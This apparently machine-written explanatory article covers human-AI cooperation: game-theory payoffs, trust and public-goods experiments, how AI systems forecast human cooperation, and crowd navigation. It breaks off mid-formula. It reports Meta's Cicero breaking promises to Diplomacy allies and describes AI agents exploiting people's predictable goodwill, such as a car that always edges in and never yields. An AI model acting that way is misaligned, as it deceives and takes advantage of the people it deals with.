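# Human-AI cooperation and the exploitation of goodwill

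## Cooperation, goodwill and exploitation: the basic ideas

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do their work only if people cooperate with them. A delivery robot that cannot turn a handle needs a passer-by to open the door, and a program that negotiates for its owner needs the other side to make concessions in return for its own. Such systems depend on goodwill, meaning people's willingness to make some sacrifice to help, trust, share, keep promises and return favours. Psychologists and economists call these dispositions prosocial tendencies. Most of what researchers know about the subject comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from experiments in which people play short games for real money.

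The usual example comes from traffic. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) imagine a driver stuck in a queue on the way out of the city while a car is waiting to join from a side road. Letting it in delays the driver by a few seconds. Would the driver still do it if the car were driverless and empty?

Suppose that many drivers would not let a self-driving car in. The car then waits. If its makers have also built it to brake for anyone who cuts in, drivers who know this will cut in, exploiting the car because it cooperates. Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher at LMU Munich and the study's senior author, said in the LMU press release *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that autonomous cars that nobody lets in will form their own traffic jams at the side of the road.

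Now suppose that drivers are generous, and that the car's software has learned how reliably they brake when a car edges into the lane. The car could edge in at every junction and never make room for anyone itself. It would then be exploiting people because they cooperate. Making the car less yielding would help against drivers who cut in, but would make things worse for the generous ones. Both problems arise because one side cooperates predictably enough for the other to count on it.

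### Five games

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate than if all act selfishly. To defect is to choose the selfish option. The two-player tables below use Karpus and colleagues' payoffs, with each point worth two cents. A's points come first in each cell.

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players choose without knowing the other's choice. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the game with two cars meeting on a road narrowed by a broken-down truck. The cars can pass each other if both slow down. A driver who expects the other to slow down can push through and force the other to brake, but if both try this, both have to stop.

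| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| A defects | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by defecting (100 against 70 if B cooperates, 30 against 0 if B defects). The same holds for B, so two players who care only about their own points finish with 30 each. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as T > R > P ≥ S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the lone cooperator's payoff. It adds the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

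The trust game removes the uncertainty for one player. Player A moves first and can either end the game or cooperate. If A cooperates, player B sees this and then decides the outcome.

| Trust game | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A ends the game | 30 | 30 |
| A cooperates, B cooperates | 70 | 70 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | 100 |

If B defects, fear of being cheated is no excuse, because A has already cooperated. Only A takes a risk, and the game isolates A's trust in B. With these payoffs, A expects to gain from cooperating only if A thinks the chance that B will cooperate in return is above three in seven, the break-even rate.

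Chicken comes closest to the merging cars. A driver who yields loses a little, but if neither yields, both get nothing.

| Chicken | B cooperates (yields) | B defects (pushes on) |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates (yields) | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| A defects (pushes on) | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

The best reply to a player who is going to push on is to yield and take 20 points, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the best reply to a defector is to defect. A reputation for always yielding loses a player points, because the other player can then push on safely.

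In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag together or smaller prey alone. A player who expects the others to cooperate has no reason to defect.

| Stag hunt | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 100, 100 | 0, 50 |
| A defects | 50, 0 | 50, 50 |

In the stag hunt, a player who defects on a cooperator earns 50 points instead of the 100 they would get by cooperating, so the game fits the definition of a social dilemma only loosely. Cooperation fails only when players doubt each other. This makes the game a useful control, because mistrust alone would not explain why a person cooperates in the stag hunt but defects in the prisoner's dilemma. That person is responding to the temptation to earn more by defecting on a cooperator.

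The public goods game extends the problem to groups. In the version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used, four people receive 20 tokens each and may put any number into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. A member who contributes *g* tokens ends with 20 − *g* + 0.4 × (the sum of all contributions). If members give all or nothing, the totals are these:

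| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A player earns 12 more tokens by keeping their 20 than by giving them, however many others give. Keeping them is free-riding, which differs from defection between two players because the loss spreads over the group and no single victim stands out.

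### How people play with other people

Real players often trust in the trust game and contribute to the project. Nobody would do either if all players were rational, cared only about their own money and knew this about each other.

Most figures on trust come from a version of the trust game that Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995. Sender and receiver each start with $10. The sender passes on any part of it, the experimenter triples that part, and the receiver chooses how much to send back. Johnson and Mislin, in *Cultures of Kindness*, pooled 84 runs of the game from 29 countries and found that senders passed on 51 per cent of their money on average and receivers returned 36.5 per cent of the multiplied sum. When the experimenter triples the money, a receiver has to return a third for the sender to break even, so on these averages a sender makes about 10 per cent on the money risked.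 *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports that senders in the original experiment lost money, because receivers returned only about 90 per cent of what senders had invested. In its own two experiments, receivers returned 60 and 47 per cent of the investment.

Results also vary widely around these averages. Across the runs that Johnson and Mislin collected, the mean share sent ranged from 9 to 89 per cent and the mean share returned from 17 to 56 per cent. Differences in procedure accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the variance in sending and 30 per cent in returning. The published version, *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. It also reports that senders in Africa pass on less than senders in North America, and that the size of the multiplier affects how much receivers return.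 The averages of half sent and 37 per cent returned therefore depend partly on how the experiment is run, and a machine designed around them as constants of human nature would rest on a mistake.

Most participants in the older experiments were university students. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) ran the game with 7,236 people in samples representative of the adult population of six rich countries. Senders passed on 60 per cent and receivers returned 34 per cent. Although the 34 per cent is close to the older average, it represents a larger return, because Kovacs and colleagues count the receiver's own starting money in the sum available and Johnson and Mislin do not. A sender who passed on 6 units would get back about 9.5, which is 34 per cent of the 28 units the receiver then held and far more than the sender would get at the older average.

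For the simpler games in the tables, Karpus and colleagues provide a baseline from online participants in the United States who knew that they faced another person. In the prisoner's dilemma 49 per cent cooperated, in chicken 69 per cent and in the stag hunt 86 per cent. In the trust game 74 per cent of first movers cooperated, and 75 per cent of the second movers who then had a choice returned the favour. Of the 43 first movers who predicted that their partner would defect, 23 cooperated anyway. A few of them may have put the odds of a return just under even, which still made cooperating a good bet, but others were probably not betting on a return at all. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, 17 of the 59 people who expected their partner to cooperate defected.

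People in public goods games differ in how they respond to what others give. Fischbacher and colleagues asked 44 students in Zurich to state how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group, and a random draw could make any of these answers count for money. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 per cent were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14 per cent gave more as the others' average rose to about half of the endowment, then gave less as it rose further. Only four students matched the group exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave less than the others' average. The researchers used this to explain why contributions fall when a group plays repeatedly. Each round, people give slightly less than they saw others give, and free riders pull the average down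 further, so contributions fall towards zero even though most members were willing to cooperate.

The result came from only 44 students in one city, but it has held up. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, reclassified the data from 17 replications with more than 7,000 people. They again found that conditional cooperation was the predominant pattern and free-riding was frequent, while substantial giving regardless of what others do was very rare. The mix of the remaining types is less stable. When Herrmann and Thöni repeated the design of Fischbacher and colleagues in Russia, they found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different distribution of the other types. For an AI system that relies on people's goodwill, the rarity of unconditional givers matters more than the exact percentages, because most people's cooperation depends on what they see the other side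 do.

### Why people cooperate, and what should happen with a machine

Players in these experiments are anonymous and mostly meet once, so concern for reputation explains little of what they do. The four other competing explanations predict different behavior when the partner is a machine.

According to theories of social preferences, people care about what others receive, out of altruism or a dislike of inequality. Kovacs and colleagues measured this with the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say. Giving in that game accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in trust-game sending, more than any other factor, including expected returns. Their measure of expectations was a single unpaid question about one size of transfer, so the comparison may understate the role of self-interest. In an earlier experiment, summarised by Johnson and Mislin, Ashraf and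 colleagues found that senders acted mainly on the return they expected, and that kindness towards the other player mattered chiefly among receivers. Whichever finding is right, a machine gives people little cause for such feelings. It has no use for money and nobody need worry that it will end up poorer, so cooperation with machines should be much lower, except where people have the machine's passenger or owner in mind.

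According to reciprocity theories, people answer kindness with kindness and selfishness with selfishness, which fits the contribution tables from Zurich. The prediction for machines then depends on whether a machine's concession counts as kindness. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may see human cooperation as a sacrifice, the outcome of an inner negotiation between selfish and shared interests, and machine cooperation as the mere execution of a program. If so, people have no kindness to reciprocate when a machine cooperates. But a player who simply matches a partner's behaviour, whatever the reason for it, should treat humans and machines alike.

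Norms work through sanctions, most of them mild. A driver who refuses to let someone in may get an angry look or feel guilty afterwards. Karpus and colleagues point out that a driverless car cannot give anyone an angry look, and it is unclear whether people would still feel guilty when the victim cannot complain. In work by Bicchieri and Xiao, cited by Johnson and Mislin, people in a dictator game who learned both what others thought right and what others actually did tended to follow what others did. If the same holds for machines, cooperation with them would depend heavily on how people see their neighbours treat them, and a local custom of cutting in front of driverless cars could form quickly.

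The last explanation is habit. In daily life people deal repeatedly with the same partners and usually benefit from being kind, so they may also be kind in a laboratory, where they don't benefit from it. If so, people should at first treat a machine nearly the same as a person, and cooperate with it less only as they learn that it neither retaliates nor remembers. A variant holds that people cooperate with humans by intuition but calculate when they face machines. Karpus and colleagues tested this variant and found no support for it. In most experiments so far, people cooperate less with machines than with people even in a single encounter. This is evidence against habit as the whole explanation, and the other three remain possible.

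### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation, in a sense that covers both the driver and the car, means gaining from another party's cooperation while withholding one's own, at that party's expense. Karpus and colleagues designed a game of reciprocity that isolates this behaviour. Player A opens with a cooperative move. Player B can then end the game with as much as B could ever gain from cooperating, or hand the decision back to A as a favour. If B hands it back, A chooses between two stars each and four stars for A alone. Each star is worth 50 cents. Taking all four unambiguously exploits B's kindness, because B took a risk with nothing to gain and A's opening move made sense only if A expected that favour. When humans played each other, 28 of the 49 players who reached the last choice took all four.

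"At that party's expense" means compared with what the party would have received if both sides had cooperated. In chicken, a player who yields to a pusher gets 20 points, but would have had 70 if the other player had cooperated too. If the comparison were with a crash, which is worse than 20 points, the pusher could claim to have harmed nobody. When the cooperating party is a machine, the loss falls on the people it serves, such as a passenger who arrives late.

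Exploitation, by this definition, requires neither malice nor awareness. The term applies to software that learned to take without giving because that policy scored well in training, and to a driver who cuts in without thinking. Law and philosophy often use the word more broadly. *Enslaving Minds*, an article on freedom of thought, considers whether the law, which has mainly dealt with the exploitation of bodies, should also cover the exploitation of people's mental vulnerabilities. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* concerns wrongs done to the machine itself. Here, exploitation requires only that one side cooperates and the other takes the benefit without cooperating in return.

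Hard bargaining differs from exploitation. A negotiating agent that opens with a low offer and refuses to budge has not taken advantage of anyone's cooperation, and the other party can walk away no worse off. The agent does exploit the other party if it gets a concession by promising one in return and then withholds its own. Honest persuasion also leaves the other party free to choose. If a stranded robot truthfully reports that its wheel is stuck and that it can offer nothing for a push, anyone who pushes it is giving it a gift.

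Honest error is harder to distinguish from exploitation from the outside. A car that pulls out because it mistakes a slowing driver for a yielding one gains at that driver's expense, just as an exploiter would. A long record of incidents can settle which it was, but a single incident cannot. If the car is misperceiving other drivers, it should sometimes lose its turn as well as gain one, and the mistakes should become rarer once engineers know about them. If the errors keep favouring the car and its makers don't correct them, the drivers who make room for it are being exploited, even if nobody intended it.

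## How a system forecasts human cooperation and acts on the forecast

A system that cannot do its job alone has to choose, at each encounter, between relying on the person and taking a safe option that requires no help. The choice depends on what the system stands to gain or lose and on predicted cooperation, the probability it assigns to the person choosing the cooperative option.

### The break-even rate

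Let C be the system's payoff if it relies on the person and the person cooperates, W its payoff if it relies on the person and the person does not, and S the payoff of the safe option, with W below S and S below C. If predicted cooperation is p, relying on the person has an expected payoff of pC + (1 − p)W. This is more than S when

p > (S − W) / (C − W)

In the trust game, a machine that moves first gets 30 points if it doesn't trust the second mover, 70 if it trusts and the trust is returned, and 0 if the trust is not returned. Trusting therefore breaks even when three in seven second movers, or 43 per cent, return trust. In the experiment by Karpus and colleagues, 55 of 73 second movers (75 per cent) returned the trust of a human partner, but only 26 of 77 (34 per cent) returned the trust of an AI system. A designer who uses the rate for human partners as the forecast expects 52.5 points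 per encounter from trusting, 22.5 more than the safe option. At the rate for AI partners, trusting yields an average of 23.8 points, about 6 fewer than the safe option.

The error does harm because the predicted and actual rates lie on opposite sides of the break-even rate of 43 per cent. Had people returned the machine's trust half the time, a forecast of 75 per cent would still have been badly wrong, but the machine would have made the right choice. How accurate the forecast must be, and in what range, depends on the stakes. If the machine lost 1,000 points when betrayed, the break-even rate would rise to 96 per cent, and the machine would do better to stay out at either rate.

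In chicken no option is fully safe, because the payoff for yielding also depends on the other player. If the person yields with probability p, a machine that pushes on gets 100p points on average and one that yields gets 70p + 20(1 − p), so pushing scores higher once p is above 0.4. People yielded to each other 69 per cent of the time. At that rate pushing earns 69 points and yielding earns 54.5, so a system that maximises its own points will use an accurate forecast of goodwill to exploit it. If the system counted the person's points as well as its own, yielding would be better at every value of p.

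### Counting, modelling and learning

The simplest forecast uses the share of people who cooperated in the past. If k of n people cooperated, the estimate of p is k/n, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 55 out of 73, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 65 to 85 per cent, well above the break-even rate. But these people had human partners, so more data of the same kind would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong rate for predicting cooperation with an AI. For 26 out of 77, the interval runs from about 23 to 44 per cent, which just includes the break-even rate, so the evidence against trusting people in this game is not quite conclusive.

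A system can also start from an old record and correct it with its own experience. If the old record holds a acts of cooperation and b refusals, and the system then sees k acts of cooperation in n encounters, the usual estimate is

p = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

If the designer bases the starting forecast on all 73 encounters between people, each at full weight, the forecast adjusts slowly. After 77 further encounters in which people cooperate at the rate they showed towards an AI partner, it is still 54 per cent, and the system is still trusting people at a loss. If the designer had given the data on people the weight of only 20 encounters, the forecast would have fallen to 42 per cent by then, just below break-even. A large body of data on how people treat each other can therefore be a handicap in forecasting how they will treat an AI.

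A system cannot reliably forecast cooperation by asking people what they expect others to do. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, only 56 per cent of first movers predicted that a human partner would return their trust, but 75 per cent of partners did.

Counts do not show what will happen when the payoffs change. A model of why people cooperate can, if the model is right. The standard one treats people as noisily rational, meaning that they usually pick the option they value more, and do so more reliably the larger the difference in value:

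p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[U(cooperate) − U(defect)]))

U is the value of an option to the person, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the option with the higher U. At β = 0 the choice is random. If U contains only the person's own points, the model forecasts too little cooperation, so modellers add a social-preference term. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, subtract one penalty for having less than the other player and another for having more. A second mover in the trust game ends up level or ahead, so only the penalty for being ahead matters. Returning the trust is worth 70, and keeping everything is worth 100 − 100γ, where γ is the weight on being ahead.

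With β set at 0.05 for illustration, a γ of 0.52 reproduces the 75 per cent return rate towards humans, and a γ of 0.17 reproduces the 34 per cent rate towards the AI partner. Someone who did not mind at all being ahead of a machine would still return its trust 18 per cent of the time, purely through noise. The model can also forecast behaviour under payoffs that nobody has tried. If a redesign left a betrayed machine with 20 points and its betrayer with 80, the forecast return rate with γ at 0.17 would rise to 50 per cent. The break-even rate would fall to 20 per cent, so the machine would gain on average by trusting people. A single observed rate cannot separate β from γ, so a designer needs choices from several games with different payoffs, made by people who know that they face a machine.

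A network trained on people's choices doesn't use the theory. It takes a description of the situation, x, and outputs the probability that the person will cooperate, f(x). Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. Given enough records, the network learns patterns that no economist has written down. But if every partner in the records was human, it has no basis for forecasting how people will treat a machine, because the records don't show whether people treat machines differently.

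### Language models asked to predict people

A designer can use a large language model to forecast cooperation without any records, by giving it a description of the situation and a question. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gave GPT-4 the instructions of 108 dictator-game experiments from 12 countries and asked how 1,000 people in each experiment's country would choose. In the 94 standard games, real participants gave away 30.6 per cent of their money on average. GPT-4 forecast 42.4 per cent, and was too high in 74 of the 94 games. It correctly forecast peaks in the distribution at giving nothing, half and everything, but it forecast that 21.6 per cent of people would give everything, when 8.5 per cent did.

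The error was larger in the less familiar variants. When players could also take money from the other person, GPT-4 forecast an average gift of about 18 per cent of the stake, but real players took about 17 per cent on average. Another six games had identical payoffs and differed only in the verb that described the choice. The share of people who acted altruistically ranged from 5 per cent with "boost" to 29 per cent with "steal", and no formula based on payoffs alone can produce that difference. GPT-4 forecast 37 and 55 per cent for those two words. Capraro and colleagues suggest that the optimism comes either from the training text or from the later stage in which human raters reward agreeable answers, but they could not test either idea.

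Forecasts of choices between gambles show a different kind of error. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts with thousands of people's recorded choices. When they prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, its forecasts correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the option with the higher expected value. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with the forecasts. Step-by-step reasoning therefore moved the forecasts closer to what a rational person would choose than to what people actually choose.

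In a social dilemma, these two errors would lead to opposite predictions, because a rational and selfish second mover keeps the 100 points and an altruistic one returns the favour. One study used gambles, which involve no other person, and the other used dictator games, which involve no strategy, so neither shows which error would have the larger effect.

Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tested 20 models on the trust game. They showed a model five past exchanges and asked what fraction the next receiver would send back. They used the answer to generate five new exchanges, showed the model those, and repeated the cycle 30 times. The influence of the first examples fades over the cycles, leaving the forecast the model tends towards on its own. The human average, from Johnson and Mislin's collection, is 37.2 per cent.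 GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast settled below the human average, so at least some models are now pessimistic rather than optimistic. Because the break-even return is one third, a system whose forecast is four percentage points too low would stop trusting people who would, on average, have repaid it.

Yan and colleagues also varied the description of the sender, who could be a doctor, an AI or a named public figure. GPT-4.1's average forecast ranged from 29.8 to 44.7 per cent, so it fell below the break-even point of one third for some senders and above it for others. The forecast depended far more on the sender's perceived warmth than on perceived competence. Yan and colleagues had no human data on the same senders to check these forecasts against. A designer who asks a language model whether people will repay a machine may get a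 yes or a no depending on how warm the prompt makes the machine seem.

The most recent models do not yet forecast well either, though their accuracy depends much on the question. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had models play each game 200 times as a participant. It then measured how far, on average, their answers would have to move along a 100-point scale to match the human distribution. Centaur, in the last row, is a language model trained further on records from psychological experiments.

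| Model | Dictator game | Trust game, sender | Trust game, receiver | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 18.6 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.8 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 16.9 |
| Centaur | 26.2 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 19.0 |

When asked to answer as one person, all nine commercial models had an error of exactly 25.8 points in the dictator game, as they would if each gave the same answer every time. When Huang and colleagues instead asked for the whole distribution of human choices in one reply, the average error over nine games fell from 26.7 to 8.9 points for Claude Opus 5, and from 21.3 to 5.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chance variation in the human data alone accounts for about 2 points. Centaur did much worse when asked for a distribution. General-purpose models seem to contain more information about how people's choices vary than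 appears in their answers as one person.

Individual people are harder to forecast. The best model wrongly predicted a player's first move in a prisoner's dilemma 44 per cent of the time when it used the player's behaviour in other games. The best error rate was 23 per cent when predictions used the player's earlier moves in the same game. General-purpose models also predicted too little variation between people. Across nine tasks, the leading ones reproduced between 53 and 70 per cent of the spread in human answers, while Centaur reproduced 93 per cent. A forecast with an accurate average but too little spread hides the minority who will never cooperate, and a machine that deals with the same people every day has to account for them.

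Some developers use language models as stand-ins for people instead of forecasting what people will do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and finds these stand-ins fairer, more cooperative or closer to the game-theoretic solution than people are. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people who played with shuffled partners cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, while several open models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time. Models can also match people at first and diverge later. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that eight of eleven models matched people's first contribution to a public good within a margin fixed in advance, but none matched their last contribution. Human contributions fall over the rounds, but seven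 of the eleven models gave more at the end than at the start. A system tuned on such partners would learn to predict that cooperation grows over time.

### Planning that stays close to human play

A system that plans several moves ahead needs a forecast for every situation its moves might create, including many that no record covers. Game-playing programs usually get these missing forecasts through self-play, improving by playing against copies of themselves. This is safe in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because an opponent who departs from best play can only help the program. But when players need each other, a partner's unexpected move can hurt both.

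*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fetch onions, fill pots and serve soup for a joint score. Agents trained by self-play scored highly with copies of themselves but much worse with people, because they had settled into routines that only a copy would follow. In one kitchen, the cooks share a ring-shaped corridor and block each other unless both go round the same way. The researchers then trained a network to imitate recorded human players and trained a new agent to play alongside it. That agent did better with real people than the self-play agents had.

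Later work found that agents can also learn to cooperate with people without human records. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent with varied self-play partners, some of them only half-trained, and it worked better with people than an agent trained with a model that imitated human players. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, had good results with people after self-play across many different kitchens. But both cooks in Overcooked receive the same score, so neither can gain by defecting. Varied practice can teach an agent to adapt to a partner's habits and skill, but not to predict how many people will give up 100 points for 70 when the other 70 go to a machine.

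The board game Diplomacy does contain that temptation. Seven players compete for Europe, nobody can win without allies, and nothing enforces an agreement. For this game, among others, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed a planning method called piKL. It starts from a network trained on human games, which gives each action a a probability τ(a). The planner then looks for new probabilities π(a) that maximise expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the human ones:

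Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/τ(a)]

Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The solution makes π(a) proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). The planner imitates people when λ is very large, and as λ approaches zero it chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, regardless of what people would do. The method applies the same calculation to every player, so it also forecasts what the others will do.

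For example, suppose the second mover in a trust game has a 75 per cent chance of returning trust, based on the human record, and earns 70 points for returning it or 100 for keeping.

| λ | Forecast chance that trust is returned | Expected payoff of trusting | Safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 48 | 30 |
| 30 | 52% | 37 | 30 |
| 10 | 13% | 9 | 30 |

Pure self-play, which corresponds to a λ near zero, forecasts that nobody returns trust. The first mover therefore never offers any, and both players end with 30 points where people often reach 70. The penalty keeps the goodwill from the human record in the forecast while still allowing for the temptation to defect. How much goodwill remains depends on λ, which the designer has to choose or fit to data. The penalty also ties the forecast to the record τ came from, even if that record shows people playing with other people.

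Cicero, a program that researchers at Meta presented in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), added conversation. It forecast each player's moves from the board and the messages exchanged, planned with a version of piKL, and wrote messages to fit its plan. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than double the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Nothing in the opponents' messages suggested that they had noticed a machine. Because they apparently took Cicero for a person, a record of how people treat each other was the right data to learn from. The result does not show how Cicero would have done against players who knew it was a program.

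Cicero was also an unreliable ally. Its designers tied each message to the moves it was planning at the time, but it replanned as the game went on and could drop what it had offered. *AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) collects cases in which Cicero broke promises to allies. Keeping its play close to human play does not prevent this, because human Diplomacy players betray each other too.

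### When the machine takes people for teachers

So far the machine has known what it wants and has had to guess what the person will do. In an assistance game it has to find out what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Person and machine share a single payoff, which depends on a goal θ that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates it when the person takes an action a:

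P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

The term P(a | θ) is the forecast probability that a person with goal θ will take action a. Since both sides want the machine to succeed, the best joint strategy has the person teach by choosing actions partly for what they reveal about the goal. A machine that expects to be taught can infer more from each action, but it relies on the person having enough goodwill to make the extra effort to be understood.

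Suppose that a kitchen robot has to make either tea or coffee, and that the two are equally likely. Someone who wants tea puts out the kettle. Someone who wants coffee puts out either the kettle or the coffee tin, whichever is nearer, unless they are teaching, in which case they always choose the tin. The right drink is worth 1 to both, the wrong drink −1, and a drink served after the robot has stopped to ask is worth 0.5. When the kettle appears, a robot that takes the action literally puts the chance of tea at two thirds, and asks. A robot that assumes teaching concludes that coffee would have meant the tin, and makes tea at once. The average payoffs are these:

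| | Robot reads actions literally | Robot assumes teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person is not teaching | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Person is teaching | 0.75 | 1 |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the ordering in this table holds for any game in which the person and the robot share a payoff. The literal robot's strategy is by definition the best reply to a person who is not teaching, so no other robot does better with that person. A person who teaches chooses the best reply to the literal robot, which can only raise the payoff. The robot that assumes teaching plays the best reply to that teaching person, which can only raise the payoff again. The payoff is therefore lowest when the robot expects teaching from a person who isn't teaching. A designer who does not know which kind of person the robot will meet risks less with the literal reading, which Milli and Dragan's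 tests on human data also supported.

Despite this result, the more trusting design can still be the better choice. In the kitchen example, assuming that people teach gains 0.25 when they do and loses 0.125 when they don't, so it does better on average when more than a third of people teach. The robot therefore needs to forecast whether a household is above or below this break-even rate. Both designs also assume that the person wants the robot to succeed. If the person is indifferent to its work or wants to mislead it, the two no longer share a payoff and the proof does not apply.

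### Forecasts that change what they forecast

All these methods assume that the forecast does not affect the person's behaviour, but knowing that a machine is forecasting their behaviour may lead people to act differently. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with 1,305 people and a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. In the main task, participants saw two boxes, and box A held one dollar. Box B held three dollars if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking only box B.

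Even so, 41 per cent of participants in the first study gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26 per cent when a random wheel had filled the box. In a larger second study, 42 to 45 per cent gave it up with the AI system and 15 per cent with a random process. Across both studies, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, although the system had predicted nothing and participants were told nothing about its accuracy. The effect also appears with human predictors. In a third study, which used imagined situations such as a job interview, 27 per cent made the equivalent choice when an AI system had supposedly predicted their behaviour, and 37 per cent did so when a human expert had.

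In a final study, participants played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. When the system always predicted that they would take both boxes, more and more of them did, and the fixed prediction became more accurate. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Learning from the payoffs explains part of the change, since box B was always empty and anyone who took it alone earned nothing. But learning does not explain why the share who took only box B held steady when the system always predicted that choice, since box B was then always full and taking both would have earned four dollars instead of three.

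The task had no partner who could gain or lose, so it shows that a supposed forecast can change a choice, but not whether it can change cooperation. If it can, a machine that announces its forecast is no longer estimating a fixed p. It needs a forecast f that remains true after people hear it, so that f = g(f), where g(f) is the rate at which people cooperate after hearing f. More than one forecast may meet this condition, because conditional cooperators may help if they hear that most people help and refuse if they hear that most refuse. The announcement could then determine whether a community ends up above or below the break-even rate.

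Even a forecast that people never hear can go uncorrected because of the choices the machine bases on it. If a machine starts with a forecast of 75 per cent cooperation in the trust game and is wrong, it will lose points, which reveals the error. A machine that starts at 40 per cent always takes the safe 30 points, so it gets no evidence of whether people would have returned its trust. If the true rate is 75 per cent, it gives up an average of 22.5 points per encounter without recording a failure. Trusting people in ten trial encounters would earn it about 62 points less on average than the safe choice if only 34 per cent cooperate, but more than the safe choice from the first trial on average if 75 per cent do.

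## Cars and robots that count on people to make room

A robot that never relies on pedestrians to step aside is barely slowed in a nearly empty hall, because it can go around the few people it meets, but in a crowd it may be unable to move at all.

### The freezing robot

Once a crowd reaches a certain complexity, a robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the freezing robot problem. A feasible path typically exists, however, as *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) points out.

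The planner first uses each pedestrian's past movement to predict where that person will go, as if the robot weren't there. Predictions are less certain further into the future, so the area where the person might be grows. The planner then searches for a route that avoids all of these areas.

Suppose ten people stand in a space of 20 square metres, and the area each might occupy widens by half a metre in every direction with each second of the forecast. One second ahead, the ten areas cover up to 8 square metres. Two seconds ahead, they add up to 31 square metres, more than the whole floor. Some overlap, but few gaps remain. A robot that travels at 0.3 metres per second needs 20 seconds to cover 6 metres, so nearly all of its route lies in the part of the forecast where every path looks blocked.

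Trautman and Krause concluded that the problem has little to do with individual prediction or its uncertainty, so better predictions of each person are unlikely to solve it. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a robot that knew everyone's exact path in advance would choose a highly evasive manoeuvre, because it would not expect anyone to change course for it. Gaps open in crowds because people respond to whoever is coming through. If a line of people stretches across a corridor, a perfect forecast of how they would move without the robot would show no gap.

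### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

The remedy is to forecast all the paths at once, including the robot's own. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, begin with a separate forecast for each person, in the form of a probability for every path the person might take. They then multiply these together and add a factor, ψ, that links them:

P(all paths) ∝ ψ × P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × … × P(person n's path)

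For every pair and every moment, ψ contains the term

1 − α exp(−d / 2h²)

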